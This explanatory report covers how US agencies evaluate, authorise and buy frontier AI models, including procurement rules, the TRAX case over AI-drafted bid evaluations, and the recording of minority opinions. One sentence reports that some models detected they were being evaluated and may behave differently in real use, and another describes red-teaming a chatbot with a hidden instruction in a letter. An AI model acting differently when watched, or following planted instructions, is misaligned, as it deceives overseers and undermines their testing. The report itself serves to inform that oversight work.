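# How governments evaluate and select frontier AI models for deployment

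## What does a government decide when it picks an AI model?

Governments use general-purpose AI models to summarise files, draft letters, write software and answer questions from staff. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and government departments normally get access through a contract and use the models in a chat window. US federal agencies' total use of AI, including other types of AI, more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

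Picking an AI model can involve at least four separate decisions. An agency can buy a model for its officials to use, authorise it to run on a government network, or approve it for a particular task. A government can also review a model before the developer releases it to the public, whether or not any official will ever use it. Different people usually make these decisions, using different evidence, and approval in one does little to determine the others.

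Each decision involves some mix of the same three roles. An evaluator tests or rates a model or a company's offer and reports the findings. An adviser provides expertise in an area such as privacy law or network security. The decision-maker, an official, makes the final choice and is accountable for it.

### One chatbot, three approvals

At a hypothetical agency that pays housing benefit, case officers read long files and write to claimants. The head of case operations wants a chatbot to summarise the files and draft the letters. She knows what a good summary looks like, and her staff will have to work with the chatbot, but she doesn't choose the supplier.

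The purchase comes first. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to assemble a team from across the organisation to list the likely risks, and to test the products on offer as far as practicable before choosing one. In the housing agency the advisers on that team are a privacy lawyer, a security specialist and the Chief AI Officer, the senior official who advises the agency's head on AI. The evaluators are the staff who run the same old case files through each competing chatbot and score the summaries. A contracting official then decides which offer does the job well enough for the price. (In a formal competition an evaluation board does the rating, and a single official called the source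 selection authority chooses.)

Agencies are short of people who can evaluate AI systems well. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs who were buying an AI system to help with benefit claims told GAO that they had struggled to choose criteria for rating bidders because they had too few technical experts. Some agencies skip the competition and order under an agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, has already negotiated. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) also advertises the chance to "test drive" models before buying.

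The housing agency now has a contract, but its officers still can't log in. Any AI system that an agency runs also needs an authorisation to operate. This second decision is about security: who can get in, where the claimants' data goes, and what happens if someone breaks in. *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, lists the authorising official, the security control assessor, the system owner and the mission owner as separate roles. For moderate- and high-risk systems, NIST's guide to this step calls for an independent assessor. The authorising official then signs the authorisation, which is a management decision that explicitly accepts the risk, according to the control text reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*.

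Buying an AI model and authorising its use are separate steps. For cloud services, a central programme called FedRAMP does much of the checking once, on behalf of all agencies. FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise chatbots for federal workers in August 2025. GSA reported a government-wide agreement with OpenAI that same month, but OpenAI (2026) did not announce its own FedRAMP authorisation, at the "Moderate" level, until 27 April 2026. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* explained that companies without their own authorisation had typically reached government customers through cloud providers that already had one. Several of FedScoop's sources thought the very low prices in the government deals were meant to hurry agencies through their internal approvals.

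This security work doesn't show whether the chatbot leaves the doctor's letter out of a claimant's summary. That question belongs to the third decision, approval for a task, where the exact task matters a great deal. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that deciding claims for benefits is such a use. A chatbot that drafts appointment letters is probably not high-impact, but one whose summary is the main thing an officer reads before refusing a claim probably is. The officer's signature on the refusal doesn't by itself change that.

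For a high-impact use, the agency has to test the chatbot on the task and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who took no part in the development then comments on the assessment, and the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. That official might be the head of case operations or her superior. Neither the contracting official nor the person who authorised the network connection has a say.

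Agencies can fail to make this third decision at all. The VA gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and cleared both for work with patient information. Doctors and nurses started using them for clinical notes. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the department's internal watchdog, found that 79 of the 135 prompts staff had shared with one another in an internal app were clinical, most of them for writing notes on patients. The VA was also piloting a purpose-built tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the Scribe as high-impact and gave it testing, monitoring and human oversight. It didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, so they got none of these safeguards, though most of the clinical prompts did a similar job.

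The VA's AI leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to a search engine and leaving responsibility with the user. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is a fair reading of part of OMB's policy. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a medical record. The extent of any harm is unknown. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reports, about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI, but the reporting form had no category for AI and nobody could trace which notes a chatbot had drafted. The head of the VA's health service accepted the recommendations, one only in principle, with a target date of April 2027.

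The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors had trouble working out when during a purchase to do a risk assessment.

In the fourth decision, pre-release review, a government assesses what strangers could do with a model, for instance whether it would help them attack computer systems. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 deals with models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The housing agency, by contrast, assesses how well a chatbot handles housing files. A model could do well in either assessment and badly in the other.

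### The model and the system around it

The four decisions also differ in what they cover. OMB defines an AI model as a part of an information system that uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole application, tool or piece of software that uses a model. The housing agency's chatbot is a system made up of a model, the agency's standing instructions to it, a search function over the benefit rules, filters on what it may answer, the login, the logs and the screen the officers see.

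Changing any of these can change the answers. When VA OIG reviewed the VA's two chat tools, neither could search the web, so neither had current knowledge. The VA later reported that Copilot Chat could search the web. A doctor who asked about a newly revised drug dose before and after that change might get two different answers, even if the model stayed the same.

Pre-release review mostly assesses the model, while network authorisation and task approval assess the system that uses it. A purchase can cover either, and is often a subscription in which the seller chooses the underlying model. Evidence about a model therefore applies only partly to a system. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated AI projects in GAO's sample said that the quality of the vendor's service affects results more than the quality of the algorithm.

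### Benchmarks, red teams and trials with users

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is the cheapest way to compare models. Software can grade the answers, and often a second language model does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing bodies, recommends such automated evaluations for their scale and consistency, since every model is given the same test. But public test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that, for this reason, NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data away from developers. NIST has also warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results can make it difficult or impossible to base decisions on them.

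A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. In the housing agency, a tester might hide an instruction in a claimant's letter and see whether the chatbot follows it. A field test records what happens when ordinary case officers use the tool without trying to break it.

These methods can give quite different results for the same product. In a pilot, NIST (2025) used all three to test applications, including a meal planner. The benchmark-style test used a prepared list of requests for hamburgers and hot dogs, some for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy or a coeliac. Red-teamers tried to get the planner to suggest recipes with forbidden ingredients, and ordinary users planned meals around their own diets. NIST combined the judgements into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

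| Application | Prepared prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application had a different job, so the rows can't fairly be compared with one another. Within a row, though, the scores depend heavily on the test method. The meal planner did worst on the prepared prompts, the travel planner did worst against the red team, and the TV guide did worst with ordinary users. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since only the human testers filled in questionnaires. But most of it remains when only the trained annotators' judgements are counted, which give the meal planner 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56. The pilot was small, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Still, an agency that had run only the prepared prompts would have had little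 warning about the travel planner.

### Why a model is harder to choose than ordinary software

An AI product can change after a government buys it. If the housing agency tests a chatbot in March and the seller swaps the model in June, the March scores are for a model the agency no longer uses. Vought encouraged agencies to write contracts that require the seller to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to go back to the old one if the new one falls short. Vendors sometimes add AI to other products, as when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had never specified. Contracting is slow by comparison. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department,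 said that market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract".

A model's failures are also hard to list in advance. A buyer of payroll software can write down what the program must do and check each item. A chatbot accepts any sentence, and it may answer the same one differently the next day. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. Even a narrow tool can fail in unexpected ways. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images and found that it had trouble telling one type of dwelling from another. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

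Much of the evidence comes from the vendor, which knows how the model was built and what it got wrong in earlier tests. The agency usually sees neither the training data nor the model's inner workings. In that case, OMB lets the agency send questions to the service and study the answers, or give its test data to the vendor and receive the results. On the same day, Vought told agencies to keep the data for their independent evaluations from vendors. This instruction is hard to reconcile with the second option, because the test data is no longer secret once the vendor has run the test.

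Ordinary software has these problems too, since cloud programs also update themselves and vendors market their products. But the problems are so much greater with AI models that the decision-maker depends heavily on the judgement of the people who did the testing, and those people will often disagree.

### Those who test and the one who decides

Should the people who evaluate a model be separate from the official who decides whether to use it? The argument for separation is that evaluators who are also responsible for the budget or the launch date have a reason to reach convenient findings. US Chief AI Officers, for example, have mixed roles. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" and also gives them the job of mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. The argument against separation is that information gets lost, since an official who reads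 a two-page summary knows less than the tester who watched the chatbot fail. Separation is also hard for an agency with only three people who understand AI.

The other question is whether it helps to record the evaluators' disagreement. Suppose five people test the housing chatbot, and four find the summaries good enough. The fifth notices that the chatbot drops medical evidence from very long files, and thinks the agency shouldn't use it for refusals. If the report gives only an average score, the decision-maker never learns of this objection. She could read it in a minority opinion, a written statement of the dissenters' view and their reasons. But the fifth tester may be wrong, and a file full of objections could delay a useful tool or lead officials to skim. Evaluators may also hold back once they know that their dissent goes on the record. Whether lone dissenters tend to be right, and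 whether officials act differently after reading their opinions, are factual questions, and experiments with groups and the history of regulators who record dissent offer evidence on them.

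## How does a formal competition separate evaluators from the decision-maker?

In a formal competition, which US agencies call source selection, the evaluation board rates the offers and the source selection authority picks the winner. In most purchases the authority is the contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign contracts for the government, but the head of the agency can appoint someone else. The Pentagon's procedures require someone other than the contracting officer for purchases of $100 million or more. They also put an advisory council of senior officials between the board and the authority.

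A company that loses can file a protest with GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims, a trial court that hears claims against the government. Most of what is known about how the separation works in practice comes from these protests, because they force agencies to disclose their records.

### From the plan to the signed decision

Suppose the housing agency from the previous section runs a full competition for its chatbot. Its team first writes a source selection plan, which names the board members and lists the factors they will rate, and the authority approves it. The factors and their relative importance then go into the request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid. Federal statutes require the agency to judge the offers only on those factors. If the request lists accuracy, security, past performance and price, a board member who likes how fast one chatbot answers can't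 give it credit for speed unless speed reasonably belongs under one of the four.

The request also fixes how much each factor counts in the final comparison. In an Air Force competition that GAO reviewed, companies knew from the request that this comparison would consider only price and a subfactor called programme management, which counted for significantly more than price. The two offers in the dispute were both acceptable on the first three technical subfactors. An official who admired one company's engineering could not count it in the final comparison.

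Each evaluator reads the offers independently and records findings. A strength exceeds a requirement in a way that helps the government. A weakness is a flaw that raises the risk of the contract going badly. A deficiency is a failure to meet a requirement, or a combination of serious weaknesses that makes the risk unacceptable, and it can be enough to eliminate a bid. At this stage, the evaluator compares each offer with the request and not with rival offers. When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency bought services under its SEQUOIA programme, its evaluators gave the company Scale a deficiency for conflicting accuracy standards and inadequate quality control. Scale sued, and the case database law.co (2026) lists that deficiency among the issues in dispute at the Court of Federal Claims.

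The board then meets to agree on one set of findings and one rating per factor. Members are supposed to reach consensus through discussion instead of averaging their scores, so the agreed rating can differ from the one most of them first gave. GAO accepts this as long as the record supports the final rating. Pentagon boards rate technical quality as Outstanding, Good, Acceptable, Marginal or Unacceptable.

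These ratings leave out a lot. In a competition described by GAO, the company ABS received a rating of "Acceptable" for its technical approach, which had one significant strength, three ordinary strengths, one significant weakness and one ordinary weakness. Its rival CenCore received "Outstanding" and bid $43.6 million, against $19.7 million from ABS. An official deciding whether CenCore's offer is worth more than twice the price needs to know what the strengths were.

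If there is an advisory council, it receives the board's report and compares the offers with one another. Under the Pentagon's procedures, the board doesn't compare offers or recommend a winner unless the authority asks. The council can send questions back to the board, and it gives the authority a written recommendation.

The authority reads the reports, usually hears a briefing, and can ask for more work before issuing a written decision. Section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, lets the authority use reports and analyses by other people but requires the decision to represent the authority's own "independent judgment". The authority must also write down the reasons for any trade-off, including the benefits the government gets for paying more, but doesn't have to quantify the trade-off.

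### Who may not speak to whom

The Procurement Integrity Act forbids officials and their advisers from disclosing companies' bids or the government's internal evaluations before the award, and forbids companies from knowingly obtaining them. Once the request for proposals is out, companies must send their questions to the contracting officer. Some agencies also hide prices from the technical evaluators so that a low price doesn't influence their judgment of quality.

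For the housing agency, this means that an evaluator who sees a chatbot fail on scanned letters can't call the company's engineer to ask why. The question has to go through the contracting officer, who must treat the competing companies fairly. This applies even to a simple problem that the engineer might be able to explain in two minutes, such as a setting left switched off.

A company can be disqualified for mishandling protected information even when the government disclosed it by mistake. The Marine Corps accidentally sent protected information about a competition to Marathon, the company that already held the contract. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Marathon then failed to handle the information properly, the Marine Corps disqualified it, and the Court of Federal Claims upheld the disqualification.

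Inside the government, the separation is much weaker. The authority may question the evaluators, disagree with them and send them back to look again. But it should not order them to reach a particular rating, because the board's report would then present the authority's opinion as the evaluators' own.

### What the 2025-26 rewrite changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR that would keep little beyond what statutes require. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, released the new text part by part during 2025. Agencies adopted it through "deviations", authorised departures from the existing regulation, without waiting for formal rulemaking. The Pentagon switched to the new text in February 2026.

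The Council shortened the part on negotiated contracts, which contains the source selection rules, and moved much of the practical advice into companion guides that agencies don't have to follow. Agencies must still publish the evaluation factors and stick to them, because statutes require it. The evaluation board and the advisory council depend more on each agency's own procedures, which the rewrite gives agencies more room to simplify. A housing agency that needed to move quickly could reasonably run a competition with three evaluators and no advisory council.

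In the autumn of 2026 the National Law Review, a legal news site, suggested that future bid protests may depend less on whether an agency used AI than on whether the record shows meaningful human judgment.

### An invented example: paying more for the better model

In a hypothetical competition, a housing agency has told bidders that accuracy matters most, then security, then past performance, and that the three together are significantly more important than price. The evaluation board runs the same 400 old case files through each company's chatbot and counts the summaries that omit an important fact. It finds 6 for Chatbot A, 19 for B and 41 for C.

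| Offer (invented) | Accuracy | Security | Past performance | Price over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outstanding | Good | Satisfactory confidence | $12.4 million |
| B | Good | Good | Substantial confidence | $9.1 million |
| C | Acceptable | Outstanding | Satisfactory confidence | $7.8 million |

This request requires the authority to make a trade-off, so she may lawfully choose A even though it costs $3.3 million more than B. If the contract had to go to the cheapest acceptable offer, C would win and she would have no trade-off to make.

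Her written decision has to explain what the government gets for the $3.3 million. She might write that the agency summarises 60,000 files a year, so B's 13 extra failures in 400 files would mean about 1,950 more faulty summaries a year, or 9,750 over five years. Avoiding each one would then cost about $340. She thinks that is cheap, because a missed medical report can lead to a wrong refusal, an appeal and months without rent money for the claimant. She also has to address B's better record on past contracts and explain why C's stronger security doesn't make up for 41 bad summaries.

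She could have left out the arithmetic, and perhaps she should treat it with some suspicion, since it extrapolates from a test of 400 files to five years and ignores the omissions that officers would catch. But she can't simply write that A is superior and worth the premium. In the AccelGov case, the Court of Federal Claims found a decision like that too glib. PubKGroup's *Best Value Tradeoff Requires More than Boilerplate Pablum* explains that the agency had to say why it was willing to pay more for the better proposal. A poorly explained evaluation is just as risky. In January 2026, the same court blocked an Army order because the Army hadn't explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

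She could also have lawfully chosen B. Officers may read the full file before any refusal and catch most of the omissions, in which case $3.3 million is a lot to pay for fewer corrections. GAO and the court check whether the choice was reasonable, followed the published factors and has documented reasons, not whether it was the best choice.

Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) describes a real award that followed the same pattern. The Army chose TRAX, a contractor that runs test ranges, over Southwest Range Services, which had offered to do the work for $725 million. The Army thought TRAX's advantages in management, the most important factor, were worth the extra $55 million. GAO upheld the award, finding the Army's comparison reasonable and adequately documented. Southwest Range Services had found a clear error in the evaluation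 of past performance, but it couldn't show that the error had hurt its chances. GAO applies this test of harm, called prejudice, to every protest, so many real mistakes don't change the award.

### When the authority disagrees with the board

In the invented example, the board rated B "Good" because 19 failures in 400 seemed few. Suppose the authority opens the test file and finds that 15 of those 19 failures were omissions of medical evidence in very long files. She thinks this pattern is a serious risk in refusals, so she judges B to be weaker than the board did.

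GAO has held since *Grey Advertising* (1976) that evaluators' scores and ratings guide the official who chooses the winner but don't bind that official. The official may disagree with the evaluators if her view of the difference between two offers is reasonable and justified under the published factors. She should identify the finding she disagrees with, point to the evidence, and connect it to a published factor, such as accuracy. She may also decide that the gap between "Outstanding" and "Good" is too small to justify a higher price.

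This freedom is dangerous if the authority has a private reason to prefer one company. In 2001 Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, was the source selection authority for a contract to modernise the electronics of C-130 transport aircraft. She chose Boeing, which had given jobs to her daughter and her daughter's fiancé. Druyun pleaded guilty to a conflict-of-interest offence in 2004 and admitted that she had favoured the company. In *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company* (2005), GAO upheld the losing bidders' protests because the Air Force couldn't show that her bias had made no difference to the award.

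GAO also prefers reasons that officials wrote down before a protest. In a decision reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, the head of a past performance team claimed after a protest that the team had relied on an updated questionnaire about one of the bidder's earlier contracts. GAO found this inconsistent with the team's report from the time, which relied on the questionnaire's "good" ratings. The source selection authority had quoted the same ratings in the selection decision.

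An agency can still openly reverse its decision. The Defense Logistics Agency rejected a software bid from Oakland Consulting as deficient and gave the order to another company. It then discovered that it had treated the two bids unequally, and gave Oakland the $130 million order instead. Bloomberg Government's *DOD Agency Correctly Addressed Disparity Before Software Award* (2026) reports that the Court of Federal Claims accepted the reversal, noting that the agency had explained its error, how it happened and why the new result made sense.

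### TRAX and the AI-written evaluations

People wrote the evaluations in all of these cases, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) found no acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

The leading case involves the same two companies as the $780 million award, with their positions reversed. The Army gave Southwest Range Services a contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, worth $449 million according to Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026). TRAX protested to GAO and lost in May 2026. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) deals with an alleged conflict of interest and the quality of the evaluation. GAO acknowledged that the board had mistakenly assigned TRAX one weakness, but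 judged the error harmless.

TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. It called the mistaken weakness "a classic AI hallucination" and alleged that nobody on the board had checked the invented references to its proposal. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges several hallucinations. TRAX also argued that the source selection authority had adopted the board's findings without independent judgment. The Army said the authority hadn't used AI to evaluate proposals, but TRAX said the Army wouldn't say whether the board had. If TRAX was right about all of this, an AI error could have passed from the board to the authority without any human assessing it.

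The court's opinion, made public on 22 September 2026, gives a more complicated account than the complaint. According to the National Law Review, which has the fullest description of the opinion, an Army analyst whose job was to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for future competitions ran three real proposals through it while the competition was still going on. The government first told the court that the board had looked at only one of the resulting reports and found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range Services had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

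The government wanted to keep the AI reports out of the administrative record, the file on which the court reviews a decision, because it said the Army hadn't used them. The court ordered them included because they directly assessed the competing proposals and so bore on the decision. The government said the analyst had produced them after the board finished, but the court doubted this because one AI report overlapped heavily with the board's final evaluation. Officials had also read the reports, and for one company the whole board had met to look at the AI's output. The court reasoned that officials had considered the reports once the reports were in front of them, whatever they thought of the contents.

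With the AI's reports in the file, the court could compare them with the Army's evaluation. It found passages on the third company that were nearly identical, sentence for sentence. This is strong evidence that somebody on the board copied from a tool the government had described as a failed experiment.

TRAX still lost. The third company wasn't the one suing. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range Services overlapped only minimally with the AI reports. TRAX couldn't show that the AI had caused any error in the findings it challenged, or why the use of AI by itself would make those findings unreliable. The court wrote that "more is needed" and refused to give the Army's findings less deference.

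Before the ruling, Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, had told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove that a human had reviewed and stood behind whatever the AI produced. In TRAX, the company instead had to find the error and connect it to the AI, using reports it had only because the court had insisted.

After the ruling, on 5 October, the court asked for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they shouldn't face sanctions for misstatements about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The order almost certainly concerns the same matter.

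Agencies could avoid a repeat of TRAX by keeping no AI reports, which would be a bad outcome. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) quotes a solicitation in which the agency says that it makes all final judgments itself but doesn't save the data its AI tool generates. The law firm asks how a losing bidder could test such a tool. An earlier protester, Salient CRGT, dropped its claim that an agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators, apparently for lack of information. The TRAX ruling doesn't require agencies to keep every AI analysis, so it helps protesters mainly when the reports were kept.

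### A test office that doesn't buy anything

Outside contracting, the Pentagon also separates testing from decisions. The staff who develop a weapon want to see it in service, and they used to have a great deal of control over the tests. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials of major weapons with ordinary troops. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense, independently of the officials who develop and buy the weapons. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must tell the Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions.

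The director has no veto, so the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon that the office has criticised, but the criticism is on record and Congress has it. In December 2024 the office also issued a manual on testing weapons and other systems that contain AI.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, called much of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The director's legal duties stayed the same, so the evaluators are formally as independent as before. But with half the staff, they can't watch as many trials as closely and will depend more on data from the people whose weapons they are assessing. It is hard to tell from outside whether the testing has got worse, because the office that would report a decline has lost half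 its staff.

### Is the separation worth what it costs?

Separating evaluators from the decision-maker makes convenient findings harder to reach. Suppose the head of case operations has promised her minister a chatbot by June. If an evaluator has already written that 41 of 400 summaries are missing something important, she has to answer that in writing. Officials can still be dishonest, as the Druyun case shows, but a biased one usually has to get past other people's written findings, which leaves evidence.

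The evaluation board can also be biased. In a dispute over an Army training contract, the Court of Federal Claims found that the government had left several documents out of the record. According to PubKGroup, one was a letter that removed the evaluation board's chair and indicated that the chair hadn't evaluated the proposals fairly. The Federal Circuit (2024), which hears appeals from that court, threw out the order blocking the award but upheld sanctions against the government for the missing evidence. The losing company would have been very unlikely to learn about the chair if one person had rated the offers, made the choice and kept the file.

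Separation takes time, however. Each handover needs a document, which a losing company can then challenge. A protest at GAO can take up to 100 days, and the court ruled in TRAX's case four months after GAO did. Unlike a missile range, the chatbot that the housing agency tested may no longer be available after a year of litigation, and repeating the tests on the newer model adds more delay.

I worry more about this loss of detail in AI contracts than in missile-range contracts, because models fail in such varied ways. A tester sees the chatbot skip a surgeon's letter on page 212. The board reports a weakness in handling long documents and assigns a rating of "Good", and the council then places B slightly behind A on accuracy. By the time the authority signs, her briefing no longer mentions the letter, and nothing else in it would give her a reason to override the board, though she has the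 right to.

A remote authority may then do little more than sign. The law largely allows this, since the authority may rely on the board's work and adopt its findings. TRAX complained that this happened at White Sands. If the board had also copied its findings about TRAX from an AI report, the Army might have had no actual human review despite its two formal layers.

On balance I'd keep the roles separate for any purchase where a bad choice could hurt people or where someone stands to gain from a particular winner. For a small trial of a drafting tool, three people who test it together and let one of them choose will probably do as well, and much faster. Where the roles are separate, the easiest improvement is for the decision-maker to read some of the raw failures before signing, which the rules already allow. Reading twenty bad summaries would take the head of the housing agency an afternoon.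 But she can only read the failures that someone wrote down, and what a single evaluator noticed is often dropped at the consensus meeting unless that evaluator writes a minority opinion.

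## How are minority opinions recorded?

*Evaluation and Decision Process*, a chapter of the supplement that the US Army adds to the Pentagon's source selection procedures, contains a rule for evaluators who can't agree. Army evaluators, like those on other boards, have to reach consensus by discussion, not by averaging. The Army describes consensus as a "meeting of the minds" on the rating and on the strengths, weaknesses and risks behind it.

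In exceptional cases, a team can't agree without unreasonably delaying the purchase. The evaluation report must then give the majority's conclusion and the dissenting view, as a minority opinion, with reasons for both. The source selection authority and any advisory council must receive a briefing on the report.

The ban on averaging would matter for a tool like the housing agency's chatbot. Suppose four testers score its summaries 8 out of 10, and the fifth, who noticed the missing medical evidence in long files, gives it a 3. The average is 7, which suggests mild satisfaction all round, though none of the five holds that view. Under the Army's rule they would have to discuss the long files. They might run some of them again and find that the fifth tester is right, or that she had uploaded scans the chatbot couldn't read. If they still disagreed, the authority would get both accounts. (The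 housing agency isn't part of the Army, so it would have to write a similar rule into its own source selection plan.)

The Department of Defense's *PGI 215.300* directs buyers in every service to department-wide procedures dated August 2022. The Pentagon has had a rule on minority opinions since at least 2011, but it covers the advisory council, while the Army's rule covers the evaluators. The 2011 edition of the department's *Source Selection Procedures* required the council to document minority opinions among its members and include them in its written comparison for the authority. The edition's list of the evaluation board's duties has no such instruction. Evaluators see a chatbot's failures firsthand, whereas the council works mostly from their report.

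### Who can dissent, and who reads it

Under the 2011 procedures, people from outside the government could give input but couldn't vote on the board or determine ratings. A specialist hired to test chatbots could report a failure, but couldn't file a minority opinion about how it should affect the rating. An official would have to raise that objection. Because agencies have so few AI experts of their own, the best-informed critic on a team could easily be someone without a vote.

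The Army's rule on minority opinions doesn't settle whether a dissenter has to sign. When the Army confronts a bidder with a bad report on an earlier contract, it must not name the person who gave the report, but a dissenting evaluator's identity would be harder to hide. *Evaluator Working Papers and Notes* (Edwards, 2023), an article in a monthly newsletter on contract law, describes a protest in which Accenture challenged the rating of a rival, Deloitte. Every evaluator had signed the consensus report. If one member of a three-person team didn't sign, the missing signature would identify the dissenter. But signing is also useful, because it shows an authority whom to ask about which files the chatbot got wrong.

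The council and the authority see minority opinions, but few others do. Officials can't disclose the evaluation before the award. The public usually learns of a split only if a losing company protests and GAO describes the split in a published decision.

The Department of the Air Force's *Source Selection Team Roles and Responsibilities* requires the contracting officer to file every minority or dissenting opinion that the source selection authority has seen, as an official record that "must not be altered". The department applies these procedures to competitions worth $10 million or more. If someone later revises the evaluation, the revision goes in a new document and the original stays unchanged. The board's chair therefore can't soften an objection after the authority has read it. The chair could still press the dissenter to soften it earlier, because the rule covers only opinions the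 authority has seen.

Dissenters themselves get less protection. The Air Force tells the authority to encourage the team to raise concerns, but this gives an evaluator little to invoke if her next appraisal goes badly. Some drug and nuclear regulators have formal procedures for staff who dissent. The Air Force also considers it a best practice for the programme manager to chair the evaluation board, so an evaluator with doubts may have to argue them against the person whose programme is waiting for the product. For the council above the board, however, it prefers a chair who isn't in the authority's chain of command.

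### Why evaluators seldom write one

No agency appears to publish a count of its minority opinions, but the procedures make them unlikely. Under the Army's rule, a team records a minority opinion when it runs out of time to agree. A tester who holds out therefore knows she is delaying the purchase, and she might well settle for having her concern, such as trouble with long documents, listed as a weakness. There may be no record of her original rating, since the Army lets evaluators skip individual ratings and go straight to the group discussion.

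An evaluator's notes may disappear too. Edwards quotes experienced people from an online discussion about whether to keep them. One had chaired an evaluation board in about 2005 and threw the evaluators' notes away after writing the consensus report. Another thought the consensus report should be the only document an agency keeps, though evaluators could still express a dissent. That person worried that early notes often contain misunderstandings that the group later clears up, and that a losing bidder's lawyer can find and use them. For example, a tester might write that the chatbot invented a diagnosis and then find the diagnosis on a page she had missed. But if four colleagues talk her out of a concern, her note may be the only record of a failure they underrated.

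Some agencies have routinely discarded evaluators' notes. In a 2001 case, NASA told GAO that its Goddard Space Flight Center generally disposed of evaluators' individual documents once the board had reached consensus. GAO found this troubling, but it has long held that agencies destroy notes and scoring sheets at their own risk and needn't keep them if the final documents reasonably explain the evaluation.

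The Court of Federal Claims has been stricter. In a 2010 case brought by Pitney Bowes, a contracting officer told the court that he had ordered the evaluators' score sheets destroyed, as he always did before an award. Pitney Bowes had alleged bias on the panel, so the sheets were relevant. The court held that the rules on contract files barred the destruction, and agreed to add sworn testimony from officials to the record. The government then recovered the sheets from computer backups, and the court ruled that no evidence had been lost.

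Edwards argues that many such notes are also federal records, which officials can't destroy as they please. The National Archives' regulations cover working papers that an employee shared with colleagues for official purposes and that add unique information about how the agency reached a decision. If the fifth tester emails the team a list of the files where the chatbot dropped a medical report, and the list appears nowhere else, the agency probably has to keep it. A remark in her private notebook probably isn't a federal record.

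Officials also fear that a written disagreement will help a losing bidder, which is reasonable but probably exaggerated. Edwards found 62 GAO protest decisions since 1989 that mention evaluators' notes or working papers, and GAO had sustained only six of those protests on any ground. In the Accenture case, Accenture pointed to weaknesses in Deloitte's approach that appeared in the evaluators' 60 pages of notes but not in their final report, and argued that Deloitte's high rating was unsupported. GAO rejected this because the evaluators had met straight after each presentation to discuss the ratings, and had then all signed the report that explained them.

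Edwards's figures leave out protests that ended before GAO could decide them. SmallGovCon's *GAO to Federal Agency* explains that an agency with inadequate documentation is more likely to take corrective action, such as redoing the evaluation, which spares it from sharing its records with the protester. An embarrassing note could also lead an agency to take corrective action, and that protest would not be counted.

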